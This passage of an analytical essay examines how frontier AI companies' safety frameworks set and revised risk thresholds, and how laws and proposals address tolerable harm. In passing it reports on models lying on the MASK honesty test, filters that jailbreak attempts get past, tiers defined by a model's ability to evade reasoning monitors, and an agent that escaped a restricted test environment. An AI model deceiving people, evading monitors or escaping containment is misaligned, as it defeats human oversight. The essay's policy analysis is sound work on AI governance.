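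The word "uniquely" can make a threshold much harder to cross. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be the only one that could enable an attack, so each company could conclude that its own model falls below the threshold. This would be an extreme case of the "risk creep" that concerns the Frontier Model Forum. The condition makes more sense if models are compared with books, search engines and other tools that existed before AI.

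In version 2, Meta mostly uses that comparison. It considers what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model doesn't make Meta's look harmless. It also changed the main test from uniquely enabling a scenario to "substantially" contributing to one:

- A model is High if its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario.
- A model is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so. It is also Critical if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards can't prevent this in the planned form of release.

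The last condition makes the threshold depend partly on feasibility. Two equally capable models could end up at different levels because one company has a good filter and the other doesn't, even though Meta describes the levels as ratings of risk before safeguards. This dependence is protective here, because a lack of safeguards moves a model into the stricter category. But at that level, Meta promises to prevent theft of the model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its security commitment for High models has no such condition.

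Before releasing a High or Critical model, Meta must reduce the model's risk to "moderate or lower", meaning that the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. For a Critical model, Meta must do this before continuing development. OpenAI had a similar fixed limit for release in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

### Meta's numbers

Meta put some figures on these descriptions. For cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't release it before completing harder tests. This trigger is sensitive because a model that solved a puzzle in only 13% of single attempts would have about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts were independent.

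The model stays High if, for example, it then breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alarms. Meta uses the easy tests to rule out danger, so it needs to be confident that a model scoring below 75% is safe, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much harm corresponds to 75%. It could justify that confidence by showing that models below 75% always fail the harder tests.

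The figures for biological safeguards are harder to defend. Meta says, as an example, that it would accept a model that refuses or responds safely to at least 80% of the questions on BioTIER, a test of information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. Meta may raise these figures for more dangerous models or riskier forms of release.

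The share of attacks that safeguards prevent can differ from the refusal rate. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five questions and the model refuses 40% of the time. If the attacker asks each question once, the chance of getting all five answers is about 8%. With three tries at each, it is about 72%, assuming each try is independent. The same refusal rate could therefore be fairly good or almost useless, depending on how persistent the attacker is and whether the company bans people who keep asking.

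Even so, a model that gives dangerous answers to 60% of questions under attack would very likely contribute substantially to a scenario. To argue otherwise, Meta would need to show that those answers were of little use or that other barriers would stop the attacker.

The figures don't match what safeguards can achieve either. Meta published version 2 on the same day it released a model named Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that the model refused 98% of requests on one biological weapons test. If that test is comparable to BioTIER, Meta could already do far better than its 80% minimum. Meta seems neither to have derived the minimum from a tolerable level of harm nor to have set it at the limit of what was feasible, and the minimum would allow it to release much weaker safeguards.

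Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that Version 2 also added loss of control. Meta looks for two failures that could come before a disaster: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. It chose them partly because it can measure them and partly because it doubts that anyone can foresee every disaster an uncontrolled AI system might cause. This approach is sensible, but it moves the threshold further from any estimate of harm. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was not autonomous enough to pose these risks.

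### xAI's limits on test scores

xAI, which makes the Grok models, took a different route and set numerical limits on test scores. It had a draft framework by the time of METR (2025)'s comparison of policies that March, and published the finished version on 20 August. In that version, xAI (2025) said it was particularly concerned with requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It then set two conditions for deploying a model:

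- It must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie less than half of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty.

These rules are easy to check because they use numbers, but it is hard to find out how much harm either number represents. METR listed eight companies whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development. xAI was not among them, so the limits on deployment were an important part of its policy.

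MASK contains 1,000 questions. Testers put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask it separately what it believes. If the two answers conflict, they count the first as a lie. xAI included the test because a model that deceives people may be harder to control. But it gave no reason for setting the limit at 50%, and no evidence that a model that lies 49% of the time is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that lies 51% of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do" with catastrophic misalignment.

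The limit did fit the model that xAI was selling. On the day it published the framework, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 43%. That score already included the effect of a safeguard, an instruction telling the model to be honest. Later results were less comfortable:

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
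| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, with different marking |

Six days after xAI published the limit, Grok Code Fast 1's score exceeded it, and the company released the model anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) did not mention the limit. It argued that the score raised no serious concern because people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. It also suggested that safety training might have contributed to the score by teaching the model to answer anything that didn't show clear criminal intent.

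xAI's argument may be right about this test, since lying in conversation matters less in a tool that mostly writes code. But the framework made the limit a condition for deployment and contained no exception for programming models. It did allow that the benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. xAI didn't make that case for Grok Code Fast 1.

The next models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reported that Grok 4 Fast met it only when the model reasoned before answering. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), one version of the model met it by one percentage point. Scores have improved sharply since then, but the improvement is hard to interpret because xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified version of MASK. For Grok 4.6, the company used another version that doesn't count an answer as a lie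 if the model is obviously playing a role. That version may be fairer, but its scores can't be compared with a limit set for the original.

The limit on restricted questions is more closely tied to a real harm, because xAI worked with biosecurity specialists to identify which steps in making a weapon a model should refuse to help with. But xAI didn't estimate how many attacks its one-in-20 limit would allow, and in the invented example, blocking 95% of misuse was far from enough.

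The limit also doesn't specify whether it applies when users try to evade the safeguards. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked directly, which is within the limit. When testers added text designed to manipulate the filter, it missed 20%. For chemistry, the figures were zero and 12%. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got past the filter. But the higher figures are more relevant to the harm, because determined attackers would try to manipulate the filter.

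### How xAI's limits disappeared

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025, just before California's law took effect. It adopted the law's definition of catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It kept both test limits exactly as they were. The new definition covers smaller disasters, so xAI (2025) might have been expected to check whether one in 20 was still strict enough. That it changed the harm without touching the limits, or explaining why they still suited it, is good evidence that the limits never depended on the harm.

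The risk sections of the version dated 30 June 2026 omit both numbers. In them, xAI (2026) promised to estimate the probability and severity of each danger, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk was acceptable. As written, this is much closer to deriving thresholds from harm. But the sections refer to "risk tiers" without stating what they are, so outsiders can't check this better method as they could the two weak limits it replaced.

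xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) illustrates the problem. It reported that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and concluded that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. The model scored 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A year earlier, xAI had reported that human experts scored 22.1% on the text-only part of that test. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that a high score doesn't prove a model could help someone build a weapon. But without the value of the threshold, readers can't tell how much better than an expert a model would have to be to cross it.

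## What best explains the revisions: harm, feasibility or competition?

A company might loosen a safety rule because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared, because the safeguard is too difficult to implement, or because it is worried about falling behind competitors. Each reason would lead to a different pattern of revisions.

If harm drives the revisions, we would expect them to follow new evidence about threats. Some would tighten requirements and others loosen them, since some dangers will turn out worse than expected and others milder. If feasibility drives them, we would expect a company to loosen a requirement when a model is about to trigger it and the safeguards aren't ready, and to tighten one when safeguards become cheaper. If competition drives them, we would expect revisions to follow what rivals do. A company might drop a safeguard after a rival releases a similar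 model without it, or add one because a rival has shown that it works.

### The pattern of revisions

The table lists the main changes to thresholds, safeguards and limits on risk. It leaves out reporting duties, which Anthropic and OpenAI expanded over the same period. A crossing counts as near if, within about three months of the change, the company had a model close to the threshold or treated one as having reached it.

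| Date | Company | Change | Direction | Reason given | Crossing near? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3 | Looser | Less dangerous than first assumed | No | Harm |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Less frequent tests, no sixfold margin | Looser | Rushed tests, no way to calculate the margin | No | Feasibility |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security level for each ability | Stricter | Who might steal a model, and what they could do | Unclear | Harm |
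| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter | To show what needs more than ASL-3 | No | Harm |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Abilities don't come in levels | Yes | Unclear |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | End of the fixed limit on remaining risk | Looser | Lower levels had no practical use | Yes | Feasibility |
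| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer tracked | Looser | Harm not sudden or irreversible | No | Unclear |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | New clause on rivals with weaker safeguards | Looser | Rivals can change the overall risk | Yes | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | Theft by staff adds little risk | Yes | Unclear |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | Misuse could cause severe harm | Unclear | Harm |
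| Dec 2025 | xAI | Smaller disasters count as catastrophes | Stricter | To match California's law | Yes | Law |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | End of the promise to pause | Looser | Rivals, cost and ambiguous tests | Yes | Feasibility and competition |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage by AI replaces the lower AI research level | Mixed | Ambiguous tests | Yes | Unclear |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber, nuclear and radiological risks removed | Looser | None | Yes, for cyber | Unclear |
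| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | Extra capability levels and security Level 2+ | Stricter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apr 2026 | Meta | Loss of control added, broader test for other risks | Stricter | Losing oversight could come before a disaster | No, for loss of control | Harm |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | New definition of help with novel weapons | Mixed | To track the threat better | Yes | Unclear |
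| June 2026 | xAI | End of the limits on test scores | Looser | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts as acceleration | Looser | To detect runaway improvement | Yes | Harm |

Companies loosened eleven of these rules and tightened six. Seven of the eleven were loosened when a model was close to crossing a threshold, compared with one of the six that were tightened. This is weak evidence that feasibility explains the revisions better than harm does, because several entries come from the same document and outsiders can't tell how close Google DeepMind's models were to its thresholds when it tightened its rules.

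Different explanations fit different parts of a framework. Six revisions fit the harm explanation best. Five of these concern which abilities should trigger action, and the sixth is Google DeepMind's list of security levels, which are only recommendations. The four revisions that fit feasibility, competition or both concern tests, safeguards and the remaining risk. So companies seem to consider mainly harm when they decide what to worry about, and to take feasibility and competition into account when they decide what they must do.

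Even where harm best explains the revisions, companies mostly changed their reasoning, not their evidence. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy gives reasons for most of the revisions, but it cites no new attack, experiment or damage estimate for any of them. It refers instead to a better understanding of the threat or to problems that came up in discussion. A company can learn a lot by thinking harder about a threat, but outsiders can't check this the way they could check a new experiment.

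OpenAI's replacement of its fixed limit is the clearest evidence for the feasibility explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards. The old limit had therefore barely constrained it in those areas. OpenAI expected much stronger systems soon, and three months after removing the limit, it treated a model as High for the first time. But feasibility doesn't explain everything, since Meta set its minimum refusal rate well below what its own model could probably achieve.

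Feasibility and competition are hardest to separate when explaining why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A pause is always technically possible, but how much it would set the company back depends on how far rivals would get ahead and how well the company has prepared. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could withstand a pause, but its current policy has no such promise. When a company calls a safeguard infeasible, it may mean that nobody knows how to build it, or that building it would take longer than the company is willing to wait.

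### What the clauses about rivals allow

Anthropic's first policy gave rivals very little influence over its safeguards. A model could move to a lower safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as a source of that information. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and argued that its own model's catastrophic risks wouldn't become acceptable because another company's model posed the same risks.

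The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, and where AI would help with the defence. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

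In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader exception. Under the wording in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

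This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair description of the 2024 text but a generous one of the 2023 text, which covered only an extreme emergency and explicitly ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse.

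Williams and Freund argue that keeping the promise and relying on the footnote would have been worse than dropping the promise openly, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also point out that before the rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

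One of these new promises works in the opposite direction to the old exceptions. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could match it at similar or lower cost or effort, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. The rule depends on both competition and feasibility, because a rival can raise Anthropic's standard by showing that a better safeguard is practical. But it has no effect if every company waits for another to go first.

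OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, sets four conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in two ways. The rival must have released a system, not just be about to build one, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and the second requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

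Google DeepMind's adoption of its own recommended security levels already depends partly on what other developers do, even if no rival has done anything dangerous. DeepMind reasons that protecting one company's model from theft does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere, which resembles Anthropic's reasoning in 2026.

These clauses show that companies expected competition to affect their safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that a rival's conduct caused any particular revision. Anthropic's current policy describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Competition influenced the 2026 rewrite mainly through what Anthropic thought its rivals would do.

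Meta moved the other way in 2026, when it replaced its "uniquely enable" test with one that mostly leaves rivals' models out of the comparison.

### How small risks add up

A company that considers only its marginal risk can follow its own rule while the total risk grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI currently causes 100 expected deaths a year. Twelve developers each release two models a year, and none releases a model that adds more than 5% to the existing risk.

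If every model adds the full 5%, expected deaths rise to 100 × 1.05²⁴, or about 323 a year, after one year and to about 1,040 a year after two. Every developer can still truthfully report that none of its models raised the risk by more than 5%.

A fixed baseline would slow this growth. If developers always compared a new model with the original 100 deaths, each model could add at most five, and the total would reach 220 after one year and 340 after two. The total would still grow with the number of models. Only a limit on total deaths would stop that, and no developer can enforce such a limit alone.

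Marginal risk is even more misleading when attackers can choose between models. In the earlier invented example of biological attacks, a model without safeguards added 2,000 expected deaths a year, and safeguards that blocked 95% of misuse cut this to 100. Now suppose two companies offer equally capable models, their safeguards block the same attempts, and attackers use whichever model is easier to misuse:

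| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps safeguards** | 100 deaths a year | 2,000 deaths a year |
| **Company drops safeguards** | 2,000 deaths a year | 2,000 deaths a year |

Once the rival drops its safeguards, the company's own safeguards no longer save anyone. The company can then drop them too and correctly say that its marginal risk is zero. The rival can make the same argument about its own model. Neither can reduce the total alone, although together they could cut it by 95%.

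OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk wouldn't prevent this, because dropping the second set of safeguards wouldn't increase that risk. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep it from removing its safeguards completely, but it could still weaken them a great deal.

Anthropic's current policy deals with the problem through disclosure. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish four things:

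- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how much this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

In the example, these rules would require the company to report the 2,000 deaths as well as the zero, but not to keep its safeguards.

### Restricting a model without a threshold

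In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyberattack abilities, even though cyberattacks were not a formal category in Anthropic's policy and the company had removed its last references to them in February. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that companies do only what their rules or rivals force them to.

Anthropic had taken the danger more seriously in earlier versions. The 2023 policy named cyber threats as a possible source of catastrophe and required experts to test for them before release. By version 2.2, Anthropic had put cyber operations under "ongoing assessment". It thought they might need ASL-3 safeguards, but that these could prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. It planned to consider releasing such models in phases or giving users different levels of access. Anthropic later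 deleted this passage, but still handled Mythos Preview roughly as the passage had suggested.

The company didn't explain the deletion. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see a cyber catastrophe as unlikely. A change in the meaning of "catastrophe" could also have contributed. In 2023, Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a very large cyberattack might cause that much damage. The current policy instead gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Far fewer cyberattacks would qualify, even if the threat hadn't changed. The blogger thezvi understood the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but found it odd to leave them out of the main threats.

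Harm explains the restricted release better than feasibility or competition does. A company concerned only with competition would have wanted as many customers as possible. One that followed a feasibility-anchored rule could have added the best available filters and released the model to everyone. By Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates, releasing it to everyone with filters would have left more than a hundred times as much added damage as restricting access. Feasibility still mattered, because filters can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers, and limiting access was a safeguard Anthropic could use immediately.

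The decision also shows that a framework can be a poor guide to what a company will do. thezvi takes thresholds seriously but "no longer" literally, and expects leading developers to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. thezvi also expects them to treat a clearly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically falls short.

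This describes the record fairly well, and thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release. But it means the threshold has little effect on those decisions. An if-then rule is meant to settle the response before a company has a valuable model waiting for release. If the company first decides whether the model is dangerous and then interprets the rule to match, the public is relying on the company's judgement when it has the most to gain from wrongly calling the model safe. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But a company should need much better reasons than it does now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold, and should sometimes accept real losses to follow a rule it thinks is wrong.

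Amodei views competition more favourably and argues that a company can attract staff with good safety practices, which its rivals then copy to avoid losing recruits. Amodei recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and reports that rivals soon became more interested in those practices. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

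The spread of frameworks after 2023 is consistent with this account, although the Seoul commitments and new laws also encouraged companies to adopt them. Amodei has a stake in the matter, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Both effects could operate at once. Companies may copy safeguards that are easy to adopt or that recruits can see, and still avoid those that would delay their progress by months.

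### What outside comparisons found

If companies had derived their thresholds from tolerable harm, outsiders should be able to find a stated limit and an explanation of how the thresholds follow from it. The Future of Life Institute looked for both in the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It compared the frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to set measurable limits on acceptable risk and justify them. It also checked whether each limit was tied to particular tests and safeguards.

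None of the five frameworks gave a number for tolerable risk. xAI's numerical limits were the test scores it later dropped, and the Institute found that xAI hadn't tied them to any threat scenario or safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI put numbers only on the speed of AI progress, and neither explained how it had chosen its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" of the risks without giving details. Three Chinese developers in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public framework.

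None of the later revisions in the table added a number for tolerable risk, so a company's claim that it based a threshold on harm usually rests on its own description of its reasoning. Companies could still have considered harm using unpublished estimates.

### Why timing can't settle the question

The timing of revisions is suggestive, but it isn't enough to establish a company's motives. Seven of Anthropic's eight revisions came after the start of March 2025, and much of the time since that spring has been close to a threshold crossing. Even if the company had chosen its revision dates at random, many would have fallen near one.

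The harm and feasibility explanations can also predict the same timing. As a model approaches a threshold, staff study the threat more closely and discover problems with how the threshold is defined. They also find out how expensive the safeguards are. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders in May 2025 could have resulted from either discovery or both. People within the company may have supported the change for different reasons.

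Some thresholds can change without a visible revision. In version 2.2, Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for helping novices make weapons. It kept a more precise list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to keep updating and to share with government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Changes to that list, which the public couldn't see, might have mattered more than changes to the published wording.

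Decisions to hold back a model can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an internal model, Model 2, that the company did not intend to release. thezvi thought the model might be too dangerous, Anthropic might not want to help other developers go faster, or the model might simply be specialised for internal work.

Better evidence would come from records that companies made before they knew how hard a safeguard would be to implement. If a company had estimated in early 2025 that insider theft added little risk, and only later discovered how hard it was to prevent, its explanation would be much more convincing. Researchers could also check whether companies tighten their limits when a safeguard becomes easier to implement, as the feasibility explanation predicts.

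## Do laws and recent proposals require a limit based on harm?

A government could set the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, as aviation regulators do for aircraft, rather than let companies choose the limit. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have not done so. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves, but no limit on harm.

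| Instrument | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Must the limit be stated as harm? | Role of cost and the state of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, in advance | No, the developer uses measurable levels of capability | Practices should be state of the art; the acceptance rule doesn't mention cost |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer | No, the law defines the harm and the developer sets the thresholds | Developers may draw on best practice; no rule that weighs cost |
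| OpenAI's proposal | AI companies by agreement, guided by society | No, it is a level of capability | The limit rises as safeguards improve |
| Amodei's proposal | Legislators would set the waiting period | No, the speed limit is a length of time | The wait gives safeguards time to catch up |

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from those models. Developers can comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its safety chapter.

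Under the commitments reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must specify its criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether its model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, before release the developer compares each risk with preset tiers and works out how far its safeguards reduce that risk. It then adds a safety margin, because tests have gaps and users may get around the safeguards, and compares the result with its preset criteria.

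The developer decides how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on what models can do, and set in advance so that developers can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. Setting tiers in advance offers limited protection if a company can revise its framework while a model is in training. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first having to meet it.

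The Code is structured like a rule based on harm, because the developer must first decide how much risk is acceptable and then provide safeguards that achieve it. Neither step mentions cost. The European Commission (2025) describes the chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", but using the best available methods doesn't by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. A developer could still choose criteria that its safeguards already meet. It would have to justify them, but the Code sets no maximum number of deaths to check that justification against.

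### How OpenAI and Anthropic comply

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller document for the EU. It sorts models into three tiers for most dangers. Tier 2 for biology uses the same test as the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks matches its Critical level.

However, the two documents define severe harm differently. The legal framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework's financial figure is less than a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's, but their capability thresholds are almost identical. Either the Preparedness Framework's thresholds were already strict enough to cover much smaller disasters,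 or OpenAI didn't derive them from the size of the harm. OpenAI has published no calculation that would show which explanation is right.

OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public document doesn't include these estimates or a maximum probability. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels, OpenAI won't release the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". But it judges the remaining risk partly by whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is close to circular. A numerical limit on tolerable harm would fix this.

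For loss of control, the tiers explicitly depend on a safeguard. To reach Tier 2, a model must, among other things, be able to reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. If OpenAI built better monitors, a model would have to become better at hiding before reaching the same tier. This makes sense because a model's ability to hide is dangerous only if it works against the monitors in use.

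The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, one of the dangers in the EU Code, although OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework in 2025. The law has therefore put this danger back on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI has not set a threshold or published any tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

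OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It will also publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when OpenAI loosens the framework, though it remains free to do so.

Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments separate from its voluntary policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for California's law, sorts models into tiers by capability and covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. When Anthropic removed cyber, nuclear and radiological risks from the RSP two months later, California's law still required it to keep its published commitment to assess them.

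### What the state laws define

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures determine which disasters a company must consider, but they don't limit how probable such a disaster is allowed to be. The word "material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, and it doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses a material risk.

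A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses recognised standards and best practice. A company that would accept a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe each year could comply, as could one that would accept only a one-in-a-million chance, if each described its approach honestly and kept to it. Anterola and colleagues used the law's $1 billion figure as a limit on added cybercrime, but in the law it is only part of a definition.

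Making frameworks binding could discourage companies from setting a precise limit. Exceeding a published maximum probability of harm might break the law, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would have set a legal limit on risk, though not a numerical one, and courts would probably have considered the cost of safeguards when deciding what was unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require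 large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. As Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could make it harder for a company to ignore its own thresholds. But an auditor can't hold a company to a tolerable level of harm that neither the company nor the law has set.

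Amodei has written that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough". In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government prevent or discourage companies from releasing a model that poses a significant risk of causing a catastrophe. This comes closer to a limit based on harm than the state laws do, because the government could act on the risk itself, though it would still have to decide what "significant" means.

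### OpenAI's proposal for rising limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become compared with people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Altman said the limits could rise as human abilities grew and confidence in safety measures increased (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

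Under this proposal, a company whose safeguards fall short has to wait before building something more capable, rather than lower the required safeguard to whatever it already has. In the invented example of biological attacks, the limit was 10 added deaths a year. With safeguards that block 95% of misuse, a model can raise attackers' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and stay within the limit. If engineers improve the safeguards to 99%, the permitted rise is five times as large, at 0.5 points, but the limit is still 10 added deaths a year.

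A company that lowered its requirement to match its safeguards would instead release the more capable model early and accept more deaths.

Requiring sufficient safeguards limits the pace of development only if the meaning of "sufficient" stays fixed. If companies can redefine it as the best protection available at the time, the limit will rise whenever they want to proceed. The principle behind OpenAI's proposal would sometimes require a company to wait, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But OpenAI left out most of what would make the principle binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the company didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke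 the rules. OpenAI did propose basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI wants companies to follow the same rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. It reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

OpenAI had also described what evidence of adequate safeguards might look like. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are under control. OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that making such arguments as rigorous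 as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text outside its training data. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which ranks models in the same order.

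In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

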